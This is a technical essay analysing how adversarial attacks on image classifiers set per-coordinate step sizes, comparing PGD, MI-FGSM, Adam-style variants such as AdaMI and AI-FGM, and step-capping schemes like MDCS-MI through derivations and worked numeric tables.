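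For a box lᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ hᵢ, the weighted and unweighted projections agree. As in the derivation of the sign step, the sum splits by coordinate, so the attack can minimise each term separately. When vᵢ > 0, the weight √vᵢ multiplies every candidate's squared distance to zᵢ by the same factor, so it doesn't change which candidate is closest. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) contains this observation for the one-dimensional case. The closest point is zᵢ itself if it lies in the interval and the nearer endpoint otherwise, so the projection clips zᵢ to [lᵢ, hᵢ]. If vᵢ = 0, every allowed uᵢ gives the same value, so the clipped one is still a minimiser.

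The argument still holds when pixels must stay in their valid range, because the intersection of two boxes is a box. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the limits on δᵢ are lᵢ = max(−ε, −xᵢ) and hᵢ = min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). The intervals [−ε, ε] and [−xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ] both contain zero, so clipping to one and then the other gives the same result as clipping once to their overlap.

Whether weighting the coordinates changes the projection depends on the shape of the region. The point (1, 1) lies outside the disc of radius 1, and its ordinary projection onto the disc is (0.71, 0.71). With weights 1 and 4, the projection is about (0.55, 0.83), because error in the second coordinate counts more. An attack with a Euclidean budget would have to choose between the two projections, while an L-infinity attack gets the same point from both.

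Clipping changes δ but not m or v, so a coordinate at the edge keeps building up momentum in a direction it can no longer move. If its gradient then reverses, the coordinate stays at the edge until m changes sign.

### PGD as the case with no history

With β₁ = β₂ = 0 and τ = 0, the pseudocode gives m = g and v = g², so the step is α·sign(g), as in PGD. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses v = g²/t instead because it starts from AdaGrad, whose step size is α/√t, and the factor of 1/t in v cancels that decay.

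*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a problem with dividing by the size of only the current gradient. The step size of coordinate i is then α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as gᵢ approaches zero. For MI-FGSM the step size is α/|mᵢ|. Averaging past squared gradients keeps the divisor from approaching zero just because the current gradient does. Suppose a coordinate's first five gradients are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.01. On the fifth step, PGD moves the coordinate by α. With an average of past squares, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999, the bias-corrected divisor is about 0.89, so the coordinate moves by 0.011α.

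Adam's first step is also a sign step for any β₁ and β₂. Bias correction gives m̂ = (1 − β₁)g/(1 − β₁) = g and v̂ = g², so the step is α·g/(|g| + τ), which is α·sign(g) unless |g| is comparable to τ. An Adam attack with one step of length ε from the clean image is therefore FGSM. The second moment can make a difference only from the second step on.

### Three coordinates over five steps

The table shows three coordinates with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a negligible τ. The first has a gradient of +1 at every step. The second alternates between +1 and −1. The third has a gradient of zero until the last step, when it is +1. The table also shows the ratio r at each step and the total displacement in units of α. The calculation ignores the limits of the box and treats the gradients as fixed in advance.

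| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total, Adam | Total, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternating | 1 | −0.05 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Final spike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |

For the alternating coordinate at step 5,

m = 0.1 × (0.9⁴ − 0.9³ + 0.9² − 0.9 + 1) = 0.0837,

and dividing by 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.4095 gives m̂ = 0.204. Every squared gradient is 1, so v̂ = 1 and r = 0.204. For the spike, m̂ = 0.1/0.4095 = 0.244 and v̂ = 0.001/0.00499 = 0.200. The square root of v̂ is 0.448, so r = 0.545.

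Multiplying any row's gradients by 1,000 would leave its r unchanged. On the fifth step, a coordinate with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves five times as far as one whose gradient alternates between 1,000 and −1,000. The ratio therefore depends far more on how consistent a coordinate's gradient has been than on how large it is.

The steady and alternating coordinates have identical second moments because squaring removes the sign, so only the momentum distinguishes them. An AdaGrad or RMSProp attack, which has no momentum, would take equally long steps in both. With more steps, the absolute value of the alternating coordinate's r settles at about 0.05, so its steps shrink to about 5% of the base step. Auto-PGD's momentum rule shortens an alternating coordinate's steps only to 60% of the base step.

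Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give the general form. Ignoring τ,

r = sign(m)/√(1 + (v − m²)/m²).

If m and v are good estimates of the mean and mean square of a coordinate's gradient, v − m² estimates its variance. The sign of m then gives the direction of the step, and the length depends only on the variance relative to the squared mean. For example, r is ±1 when the variance is zero and about ±0.32 when the standard deviation is three times the size of the mean. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, show that this interpretation is exact only if β₁ = β₂, with a particular running estimate of the variance. If β₁ and β₂ differ, v − m² can be negative, and |r| then exceeds 1.

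Balles and Hennig also give a reason to take shorter steps in coordinates with inconsistent gradients. If a gradient estimate has the right sign with probability ρ, multiplying that sign by 2ρ − 1 minimizes its expected squared distance from the true sign. A coordinate whose estimated sign is right 75% of the time should therefore move half as far as one whose sign is always right. Adam's factor closely approximates this rule when the noise is normally distributed.

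That argument concerns training, where the noise comes from estimating the gradient on a small sample of the data. An attack on an ordinary classifier has no such noise. Its gradient varies because the image changes, so a low r means the slope of the loss in that coordinate changes within a few steps. The rule applies directly only where the gradients are random, as in the attack by Sun and colleagues or in attacks on models with random components.

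Evidence from training is mixed on how much the per-coordinate lengths matter. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) randomly shuffled Adam's length factors among the coordinates and found that the optimiser performed much as before, which suggests most of its benefit comes from the sign of m. Orvieto and Gower trained over 1,300 language models and found that the lengths mattered more. Taking the sign of the momentum, as MI-FGSM does, closed 96% of the gap between plain gradient descent and Adam, but Adam reached the same quality with three quarters of the training budget. Replacing the variance with a fixed constant did not recover the difference.

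Consistency in this sense includes consistency of size as well as sign. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, analyses how a rare large gradient stays in v for many later steps and slows progress. With β₂ = 0.999, its influence fades over about 1,000 steps, so it barely fades during a ten-step attack. If a coordinate's first gradient is 10 and the next nine are 1, the sign never changes, but r falls to 0.54 by step 5 and 0.47 by step 10. Because of the large first gradient, the coordinate moves about 5.9α over the ten steps, compared with 10α for sign steps.

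### What goes into the average

Researchers have tried several choices for v in attacks. Two versions of AdaI-FGM, an attack by Tao and colleagues, take v directly from AdaGrad and RMSProp. A third divides the whole gradient by the average L1 norm of all gradients so far, which is a single number for the image and so gives no coordinate its own step size. Tao and colleagues cannot have run this third version as printed. With 268,203 coordinates per image and α = 2⁻⁵, an average coordinate would move about 10⁻⁷ per step, far too little to fool a model. Dividing by the mean of the absolute values instead of their sum would give sensible steps.

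The step sizes also complicate comparisons. The AdaGrad version used α = 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 with a budget of 16 levels, which is 0.0627 on a 0-to-1 scale. If α was on that scale, the attack's first step was nearly as large as a full FGSM step, while the first step of the I-FGSM it was compared with was a tenth as large.

AdaMI-FGM, from the same paper, adds momentum by including 0.07 times the previous change in the image in each step. The second line of Auto-PGD's update does much the same with a larger weight. A coordinate that stayed at its limit on the last step has a previous change of zero, so this form of momentum does not build up against the limit.

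The two attacks in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* start from MI-FGSM instead. Both use its normalised momentum, m ← μ·m + g/‖g‖₁, and both step by αₜ·m/√(v + τ) before clipping. They differ only in what they average:

- AdaMI-G averages squared raw gradients: v ← β·v + (1 − β)·g².
- AdaMI averages squared momentum: v ← β·v + (1 − β)·m².

AdaMI contains MI-FGSM as a special case, just as the gradient-based methods contain PGD. At β = 0 its second moment is m², so the step is αₜ·sign(m). This matches MI-FGSM exactly if the base step is constant. With the decaying αₜ = α/√t that the paper's theorem assumes, it gives MI-FGSM with shrinking steps. At β = 0, AdaMI-G instead divides m by the size of the current gradient, so it does not reduce to MI-FGSM, and a coordinate with large momentum and a momentarily tiny gradient takes a very large step.

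The paper presents the squared-momentum average as possibly new to optimisation in general, but Wang, Kang and colleagues (2021) had already used it in *Rethinking Adam* to train networks with their optimiser AdaMomentum, which includes bias correction. They argued that momentum lags behind the gradient, so the divisor stays small and the step long when the gradient suddenly grows, and the divisor stays large and the step short when the gradient shrinks near an optimum.

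This lag changes what r measures. The next table shows the same three coordinates at step 5 for the two attacks, with μ = 1, β = 0.9 and no bias correction. S is the L1 norm of the raw gradient, which is constant in this example.

| | Adam | AdaMI-G | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.00 | 7.81/S | 2.23 |
| Alternating | 0.20 | 1.56/S | 2.01 |
| Final spike | 0.55 | 3.16/S | 3.16 |

AdaMI moves the spike farthest, and at this iteration it barely separates the steady coordinate from the alternating one, because r now compares a coordinate's momentum with its own recent momentum. The alternating coordinate's running sum goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, so it is at its maximum at every odd iteration. Its r is zero at the even iterations, and over all five iterations it covers a little over half the distance of the steady one, about the same share as under MI-FGSM. In Adam, r roughly measures consistency,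 but in AdaMI with μ = 1 it is closer to a measure of recent growth in m.

### The scale mismatch in AdaMI-G

The S in the AdaMI-G column reflects a design flaw. AdaMI-G's numerator uses gradients divided by their L1 norm, but its denominator uses raw gradients. If the raw gradient becomes c times larger, m stays the same, √v becomes c times larger, and every step becomes c times shorter. Adam's ratio does not depend on the gradient's scale in this way.

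The first step shows how large the effect can be. Here m = g/S and v = (1 − β)g², so

r = sign(g)/(S·√(1 − β)).

Every coordinate takes a sign step of the same length, which depends on S. Under cross-entropy, S can be 900 times smaller for an image that the model classifies confidently than for one that it gets wrong. If S is 0.1 for the confidently classified image and 90 for the misclassified one, then with β = 0.9 the attack's first step is 31.6α on the confidently classified image and 0.035α on the misclassified one. At α = ε/10, that step saturates every coordinate of the confidently classified image but moves those of the misclassified one by only 0.35% of the budget.

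When the step is too long, projection hides the error by reducing the attack to FGSM, but nothing corrects a step that is too short. Steps can also become too short during a run, because S grows as the attack succeeds and the model loses confidence, and this shrinks the step in every coordinate. Squaring g/‖g‖₁ instead of g would remove the dependence on S, since the numerator and denominator would then use the same normalized gradients.

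The paper reports that v is usually larger in AdaMI than in AdaMI-G, and gives this as the reason AdaMI's perturbations are smaller. At the first step, AdaMI's v is exactly 1/S² times AdaMI-G's, so it is larger only if the raw gradient's L1 norm is below 1. If the code divides by the mean absolute value, as some attack libraries do, the mean absolute gradient must be below 1 instead, which is a much easier condition to meet. Either way, the comparison depends on the scale of the raw gradient as well as on the choice between gradients and momentum.

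### The missing bias correction in AdaMI

AdaMI's numerator and denominator have the same scale, but, as in RMSProp, v starts at zero with no bias correction. After one step v = (1 − β)m², so r = sign(m)/√(1 − β). The paper sets ε = 8/255 and α = ε/10, which is 0.8 pixel levels, and picks β by grid search. The table gives the size of the first step for several values of β.

| β | Multiplier 1/√(1 − β) | First step in pixel levels |
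|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 31.6 | 25.3, clipped to 8 |

From β = 0.99 upwards, the attack opens with a complete FGSM step, and the remaining nine steps only revise it.

Omitting the bias correction is partly justified, because it offsets the decaying base step. Consider a coordinate with a constant normalised gradient, μ = 1 and β = 0.9. With αₜ = α/√t, the ten uncorrected steps add up to 12.3α, and the coordinate reaches the edge of the box at the seventh. With bias correction, the steps would add up to only 6.6α, about two thirds of the budget. Anyone who adds the correction to AdaMI should therefore raise α as well. AdaMI's larger opening steps also make it hard to attribute a gain over MI-FGSM to the second moment alone, since MI-FGSM's first step is always 0.8 levels at these settings.

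### When the stabiliser takes over

The stabiliser τ has little effect as long as it is much smaller than √v, but L1 normalisation can make the gradient entries too small for this to hold. For a 224×224 colour image, the normalised entries have an average size of 1/150,528, or 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the square of that is 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The placement of τ matters as much as its value. Kingma and Ba add it to the square root, giving √v + τ, while AdaMI adds it under the root, giving √(v + τ). A constant of 10⁻⁸ under the root acts like 10⁻⁴ outside it. The table shows r for a coordinate with a constant gradient; without τ, r would be 1. The columns are for a gradient of average size and for gradients 10 and 100 times smaller.

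| Stabiliser | Average | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ outside the root | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 10⁻⁶ outside the root | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻⁸ under the root | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 10⁻²⁰ under the root | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, τ is over 200 times larger than the average v, so the divisor is nearly the same for every coordinate and the step is nearly proportional to m. The attack becomes a raw-gradient attack with a very short step, and coordinates with small gradients hardly move. The last row is AdaMI's own setting and shows why AdaMI needs a constant as small as 10⁻²⁰. If the code divides the gradient by its mean absolute value instead, the average entry has size 1 and any of these constants is safe.

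The way τ is set in training is a poor guide to setting it in an attack. Orvieto and Gower found that any τ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶, outside the root, gave about the same result in their language models, and only 10⁻³ was clearly worse. Wang and colleagues recommend putting τ under the root in training, because this limits how much the step can grow when gradients vanish near an optimum. In an attack on L1-normalised gradients, putting the usual 10⁻⁸ under the root would shorten the average coordinate's step by a factor of 15. The code would run without an error, and the weaker attack would make the model look more robust than it is.

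## Capping how far one coordinate may move in a step

An Adam-style attack moves each coordinate by α·r, and the update rule does not keep |r| below 1, so a coordinate can move further than the base step α. Several attacks cap the step to prevent this. PGD and MI-FGSM do not need a cap because the sign gives every moving coordinate a step of exactly α. How much a cap matters depends mostly on how the attack accumulates its gradients. It changes almost nothing in a ten-step Adam attack, but an attack that sums its momentum and uses neither a sign nor a second moment needs a cap or a similar limit.

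### Four operations called clipping

Attack papers and code use the word "clipping" for at least four operations:

- A step cap limits how far one coordinate may move in one step, for example by clipping each rᵢ to the range from −1 to 1 before multiplying by α.
- The projection clips each δᵢ to the range from −ε to +ε, which limits the coordinate's total displacement.
- The pixel-range clip keeps each value of x + δ between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255.
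- Gradient-norm clipping, a common safeguard in network training, shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold.

The Adam attack of Sun and colleagues uses the projection and the pixel-range clip but has no step cap. The projection cannot replace a step cap, because a coordinate can move from +ε to −ε in one step without leaving the box.

Gradient-norm clipping does not cap individual coordinates either. It divides every coordinate by the same number, so a coordinate whose gradient is 100 times the typical size is still 100 times the typical size after clipping. The L1 normalisation in MI-FGSM also preserves these ratios.

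### What it means for one coordinate to dominate

A step cap is meant to stop one coordinate from dominating the step, but the budget already limits every coordinate's perturbation to ε, so it is unclear what "dominating" can mean.

A large r can make a coordinate fill its budget in a step or two. With α = 2 levels and ε = 8 levels, r = 4 takes a coordinate from zero to the edge in one step. If the direction is right, the coordinate just reaches the edge sooner. If it is wrong, the attack has moved the coordinate all the way to the edge based on very few gradients, and the coordinate may have to travel 16 levels to reach the opposite edge. The other coordinates still move by their own r, but the model computes their next gradients at a different image. Auto-PGD starts by sending nearly every coordinate to an edge and is still a strong attack, so early saturation cannot be very harmful in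 itself.

One coordinate can also dominate by setting the scale for the rest. In attacks that divide the whole vector r by one of its norms, a single large entry makes the norm large, which shortens the step of every other coordinate. The budget doesn't prevent this, because the shortened coordinates are far from their limits. The large entry keeps shortening the other steps even after its own coordinate reaches its limit, because the attack computes the norm before it projects.

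### How large Adam's ratio can get

A cap on r matters only if r can exceed it, and Adam's averages put a ceiling on r. Let k be the age of a gradient in steps. Before bias correction,

m = (1 − β₁)·Σ β₁ᵏ·gₜ₋ₖ and v = (1 − β₂)·Σ β₂ᵏ·gₜ₋ₖ²,

with both sums running from k = 0 to t − 1. To compare them, write each term of the first sum as a product:

β₁ᵏ·gₜ₋ₖ = (β₁ᵏ/√(β₂ᵏ)) · (√(β₂ᵏ)·gₜ₋ₖ).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. With q = β₁²/β₂, it gives

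|Σ β₁ᵏ·gₜ₋ₖ| ≤ √(Σ qᵏ) · √(Σ β₂ᵏ·gₜ₋ₖ²).

The last factor equals √(v/(1 − β₂)), and Σ qᵏ equals (1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q). Therefore

|m|/√v ≤ (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · √((1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q)).

Before bias correction, Adam's ratio |mₜ|/√vₜ is at most (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · √((1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q)), where q = β₁²/β₂. Bias correction multiplies this bound by √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ). With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, q is 0.811. At step 10 the three factors are 3.162, 2.153 and 0.153, so the corrected ratio is at most 1.04. As t grows, the bound approaches 3.162/√0.189 = 7.27.

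The table gives the largest possible |r| at several steps for Adam, Adam without bias correction, and bias-corrected RMSProp, which has no momentum (β₁ = 0).

| | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 2.24 | 5.78 | 7.27 |
| Adam, no bias correction | 3.16 | 5.86 | 6.81 | 7.27 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| RMSProp | 1.00 | 2.23 | 3.16 | 9.76 | 25.1 | 31.6 |

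In a ten-step Adam attack, then, no coordinate can move more than 4% further than the base step in any one step, so a cap at α changes very little. A coordinate reaches the 4% only if its gradient grows by a factor of β₂/β₁ = 1.11 at every step.

Larger values of r require longer runs. White-box evaluations often use 100 steps, and a coordinate whose gradient is zero for 90 steps and constant for the last ten reaches r = 2.0. The 90 zero gradients keep v small, while ten steps are enough to build up most of m. This is the case in which a cap has a real effect on an Adam attack.

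Without bias correction, r is 3.2 times larger at the first step and 6.5 times larger at the tenth. A cap at 1 would then limit every coordinate at the first step, and at the tenth it would limit every coordinate whose corrected ratio exceeds 0.15. A capped Adam attack without bias correction therefore takes steps close to ordinary sign steps, and the cap hides the missing correction instead of limiting outliers.

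The RMSProp row shows how much momentum limits Adam's steps. If a coordinate's first nonzero gradient arrives at step 10, RMSProp moves the coordinate 3.16α, while Adam moves it about 0.5α because Adam's m contains only a tenth of that gradient.

AdaMI, an attack from *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, averages squared momentum. Its v is always at least (1 − β)m², where m is the current step's momentum, so |r| cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β), or 3.16 for β = 0.9. The companion attack AdaMI-G has no comparable limit because it divides normalised momentum by the size of raw gradients.

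Step sizes are much less limited when an attack sums momentum without a second moment. In MI-FGSM (Dong et al.), the momentum m is a plain running sum. If the code scales gradients to a mean absolute value of 1, a coordinate with a steady gradient of average size has m = 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 over ten steps. Moving it by α·m at each step would move it 55α in total, and a coordinate with 20 times the average gradient would move 1,100α. MI-FGSM avoids this by using only the sign of m. An attack that keeps the magnitudes in m has to limit them in some other way.

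### One step under five rules

Suppose r = (3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.2) at every step, with α = 2 levels and ε = 8 levels. A default Adam attack cannot produce a value of 3 before step 187, but an attack without bias correction can produce it on the first step. The table shows how far each coordinate moves per step, in pixel levels, and how many steps the second coordinate needs to reach the edge of the box.

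| Rule | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Steps for coord. 2 to saturate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap: α·r | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 8 |
| L2 rescaling: α·√4·r/‖r‖₂ | 3.90 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.26 | 13 |
| L-infinity rescaling: α·r/‖r‖∞ | 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 24 |
| Clipping each rᵢ to [−1, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 8 |
| Sign: α·sign(r) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Elementwise clipping slows only the first coordinate, which now saturates in four steps instead of two. L-infinity rescaling slows the first coordinate by the same amount but also reduces all the others to a third of their speed. After ten steps, the second coordinate would be at 3.3 levels under L-infinity rescaling and at the full eight under clipping.

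The two rescaling rules behave very differently on a real image because one outlier hardly affects the L2 norm of so many coordinates but determines the L-infinity norm. Suppose one coordinate out of 150,528 has r = 3 and the rest have r = 0.5. The root-mean-square value of r is then almost exactly 0.5, so L2 rescaling doubles the ordinary coordinates' moves to about two levels. It also moves the outlier 12 levels, which the projection cuts to eight. L-infinity rescaling still divides every coordinate's move by 3.

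Rescaling also differs from a cap when r is small everywhere. If every coordinate's gradient keeps changing sign and no |rᵢ| exceeds 0.1, a capped Adam attack takes short steps, because a cap never lengthens a move. Momentum and the second moment are meant to produce these short steps, but rescaling by the L-infinity norm lengthens each one until its largest coordinate move is α, regardless of past gradients.

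### L2 rescaling in AI-FGM

The Adam attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, called AI-FGM, uses L2 rescaling. At each step it:

1. divides the gradient by its L1 norm;
2. updates m and v as in Adam, with β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999;
3. computes s = m/(√v + τ), without bias correction;
4. moves the image by αₜ·s/‖s‖₂;
5. clips the perturbation to the budget.

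The step lengths αₜ add up to ε√N, where N is the number of coordinates. This is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε, and the total length of ten I-FGSM steps of ε/10. Each αₜ is proportional to Adam's bias-correction factor, √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ), so the correction determines how the step length changes during the attack. With ε = 16 levels and ten steps, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is 3.1 levels at the first step and 1.0 at the last.

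The paper uses an L2 norm because a sign would turn the attack back into MI-FGSM, but an L2 norm does not cap how far individual coordinates move. If the root-mean-square value of r is 0.25 and one coordinate has a perfectly steady gradient, so that |r| = 1, that coordinate moves four times the typical distance. At the first step all the ratios have the same size, apart from the effect of τ, so the attack takes a sign step of about three levels, and coordinates move different distances only in later steps.

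*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) applies the same rescaling to the raw gradient, with no second moment. It scales g to the L2 length of the sign vector, which is √N when no gradient entry is zero. Raw gradients vary far more between coordinates than Adam's ratios do, and the paper reports that the attack performs worse when the projection clips a large share of the coordinates. The four-coordinate example suggests why. The first coordinate accounts for 95% of the squared length of r. Once it has saturated, the projection discards its move at every step, but that move still counts toward the norm, so the other coordinates keep moving slowly.

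One could avoid this waste by computing the norm only over coordinates that can still move. In the example with L-infinity rescaling, the second coordinate would then speed up to two levels per step once the first saturated, and would reach the edge after eight steps instead of 24.

### L-infinity rescaling in the Label Universal Targeted Attack

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019), in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, looked for a single perturbation that makes a model assign a chosen wrong label to almost any image of one class. At each iteration the attack draws a random batch, half from that class and half from other classes. It computes gradients that push the first half towards the wrong label and the second half towards their correct labels, scales the two sets of gradients to a comparable size, and averages them.

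The attack uses the average gradient to update Adam's two moments, with the default decay rates and bias correction. It divides the first moment by the square root of the second, scales the result to an L-infinity norm of 1, adds it to the perturbation and projects. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and there is no separate base step size, so the coordinate with the largest update moves exactly one level per iteration and most others move less.

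Akhtar and colleagues considered taking the sign instead, and noted that this would cancel the benefit of the second moment, which shortens the steps in coordinates whose gradient varies a lot. This reasoning applies better to their attack than to most others, because it computes the gradient from a random sample of images, which makes the gradient noisy.

L-infinity rescaling slows the attack, which is acceptable here because the attack runs until the perturbation fools the model on a chosen share of the images. Over a long run, Adam's largest ratio can in principle reach 7.27, and rescaling then makes all the other coordinates move up to 7.27 times more slowly. Rescaling would make little difference in a short attack, because all bias-corrected ratios are ±1 at the first step, and the largest stays close to 1 for the next nine steps if at least one coordinate in the image has a steady gradient.

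### MDCS-MI line by line

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (February 2026) puts a cap on summed momentum. In MI-FGSM, a coordinate's step size, α/|mᵢ|, grows whenever |mᵢ| shrinks. The paper's method, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), prevents this growth, and MDCS-MI is the version built on MI-FGSM.

The attack keeps one extra array, the scale d, with an entry for every coordinate:

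1. Start from the clean image, with m = 0 and every entry of d equal to 1.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current image, and update m ← βₜ·m + g/‖g‖₁.
3. Update the scale of each coordinate: dᵢ ← min(1/|mᵢ|, dᵢ).
4. Move each coordinate by αₜ·dᵢ·mᵢ and project.
5. After T steps, return the last image.

The experiments set β = 0.999, so over ten steps m is practically an unweighted sum. Line 3 keeps dᵢ at or below 1/|mᵢ|, which caps the move αₜ·dᵢ·|mᵢ| at αₜ. It also keeps the new dᵢ from exceeding the old one, so the scale can fall but can't rise. MI-FGSM is the same algorithm with dᵢ = 1/|mᵢ| at every step, regardless of its earlier values.

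Unrolling line 3 gives a simpler description. After any number of steps,

dᵢ = 1/max(1, largest |mᵢ| so far),

so a coordinate moves by αₜ·mᵢ until its momentum passes 1, and from then on by αₜ times its momentum as a fraction of its own record. Where Adam divides by a running average of past sizes, MDCS-MI divides by a running maximum.

The table shows a coordinate whose gradient reverses after three steps. Gradients have size 1, β = 1, and both attacks use the same base step, which is also the unit of distance.

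| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Momentum m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Scale d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Displacement, MI-FGSM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Displacement, MDCS-MI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3 | 2 |

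While the gradient is steady, the two attacks move together. After the gradient reverses, both keep moving in the old direction until m reaches zero, but MDCS-MI slows down and overshoots half as far as the other attack. It also moves back more slowly at first, and by step 9 the two attacks are in the same place.

Because the scale never grows back, an early gradient spike can slow a coordinate for the rest of the run. Suppose a coordinate's first two gradients are +20 and −20 and the next eight are +1. Its momentum returns to zero at step 2 and then climbs from 1 to 8, but its scale stays at 1/20. Over those last eight iterations, MI-FGSM would move the coordinate eight base steps, while MDCS-MI would move it 1.8. Adam has a similar weakness because its second moment decays slowly.

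The projection formula in the printed algorithms multiplies the updated image by 1/√dᵢ before clipping. This factor should not be there, because the weighted projection onto a box is plain clipping. With dᵢ = 1/4, the factor would move a pixel from level 100 to 200, and clipping would then leave it at the top of its range whatever its gradient.

One variant of MDCS is for OPS, an attack that averages gradients over many random transformations of the image. The variant's pseudocode computes the new scale from the previous step's momentum instead of the current one. At the first step the previous momentum is zero, which leaves the scale at 1, so a coordinate with a normalised gradient of 5 would move five base steps. The cap holds only if the scale uses the current momentum.

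### When the cap in MDCS-MI binds

The cap limits a coordinate's step only when |mᵢ| exceeds 1, and whether that happens depends on the normalisation. The printed formula divides each gradient by its L1 norm, so after ten steps |mᵢ| can reach 1 only if the coordinate accounts, on average, for at least a tenth of the gradient's L1 norm. On a 224×224 colour image, that is about 15,000 times an average coordinate's share, so the cap would almost never take effect.

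The scale would then stay at 1 everywhere, and each coordinate would move by αₜ·mᵢ. The experiments use a budget of 16 levels, ten steps and αₜ = εγ/T, with γ between 2 and 4, so the base step is at most 6.4 levels. Over the whole attack, an average coordinate with a steady gradient would move about 0.002 levels. A change this small could not fool a model, but MDCS-MI does fool models, so the code must scale gradients differently from the printed formula.

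The likely explanation is that it divides by the mean absolute value, as Torchattacks does in its MI-FGSM. The average size of a gradient entry is then 1, so the cap binds often. If, for illustration, entry sizes follow an exponential distribution and each coordinate's gradient stays constant, the cap binds on 37% of coordinates at the first step, 61% at the second and 90% at the tenth. Under these conditions, MDCS-MI becomes more like MI-FGSM during the run, and the two attacks differ mainly in coordinates with small gradients and in coordinates whose momentum has fallen from its peak.

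This dependence on units comes entirely from the starting value of d. If d started at infinity instead of 1, the scale would be 1 over the largest |mᵢ| so far, the step would be αₜ times a unitless ratio, and the choice of normalisation would not matter. Every coordinate's first move would then be a full sign step. Starting at 1 lets coordinates with small gradients take smaller first steps, but the attack then works only if gradients are normalised so that 1 is a typical size for a coordinate.

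A coordinate with a small gradient can still reach the edge, because γ makes the base step longer than MI-FGSM's ε/T. If its gradient stays at a times the average, with a small enough that the cap never limits its moves, its ten moves add up to 55a·εγ/10. It therefore reaches the edge if a is at least 1/11 for γ = 2, or 1/22 for γ = 4. A coordinate with an average gradient gets there in five steps for γ = 2 and three for γ = 4. The paper reports that success against the model it tested stopped improving once γ passed 2.

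The longer base step complicates the comparison with MI-FGSM, whose step is 1.6 levels at these settings. MDCS-MI's cap is two to four times that length, so a coordinate with a steady gradient moves faster under MDCS-MI. Some of the difference between the two attacks may come from γ rather than the decreasing scale. Running MI-FGSM with the same longer steps would separate the two effects.

The same paper mentions GRA, an earlier transfer attack that also shortens steps coordinate by coordinate. GRA multiplies the step by a decay indicator that responds to fluctuations in the sign of the update. MDCS instead responds to the size of the momentum, which falls when the gradient reverses but also when it fades without reversing.

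### An adjustable cap, and the cost of capping too much

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, generalised line 3 to

dᵢ ← min(c/|mᵢ|, dᵢ),

still starting from 1. They write the constant as γ, a letter that the earlier paper uses for the length of the base step. The longest possible move is now c·α, and the cap binds once |mᵢ| passes c. Setting c = 1 gives back MDCS-MI. As c goes to infinity, d stays at 1 and the attack takes uncapped steps of α·m, so removing the cap leads to a raw momentum step and not to the sign step of MI-FGSM.

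Raising c therefore lengthens the longest allowed move and lets more coordinates keep their relative sizes. Dividing α by c keeps the longest allowed move fixed, which isolates the second effect. The table shows the result for r = (3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.2), with plain elementwise clipping to [−c, c] and a longest allowed move of two levels.

| Cap c | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Same as |
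|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Sign step |
| 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 1.78 | −0.89 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Clipping to [−1, 1] |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.13 | L-infinity rescaling |

Once c falls to the smallest |rᵢ|, every coordinate hits the cap and the attack takes a sign step. The second moment then has no effect, because clipping has removed the differences in magnitude that it created. If c equals the largest |rᵢ|, nothing is clipped and the outlier sets the scale for the other coordinates. A useful cap lies between these values, low enough to clip the few extreme entries and high enough to leave most entries unchanged.

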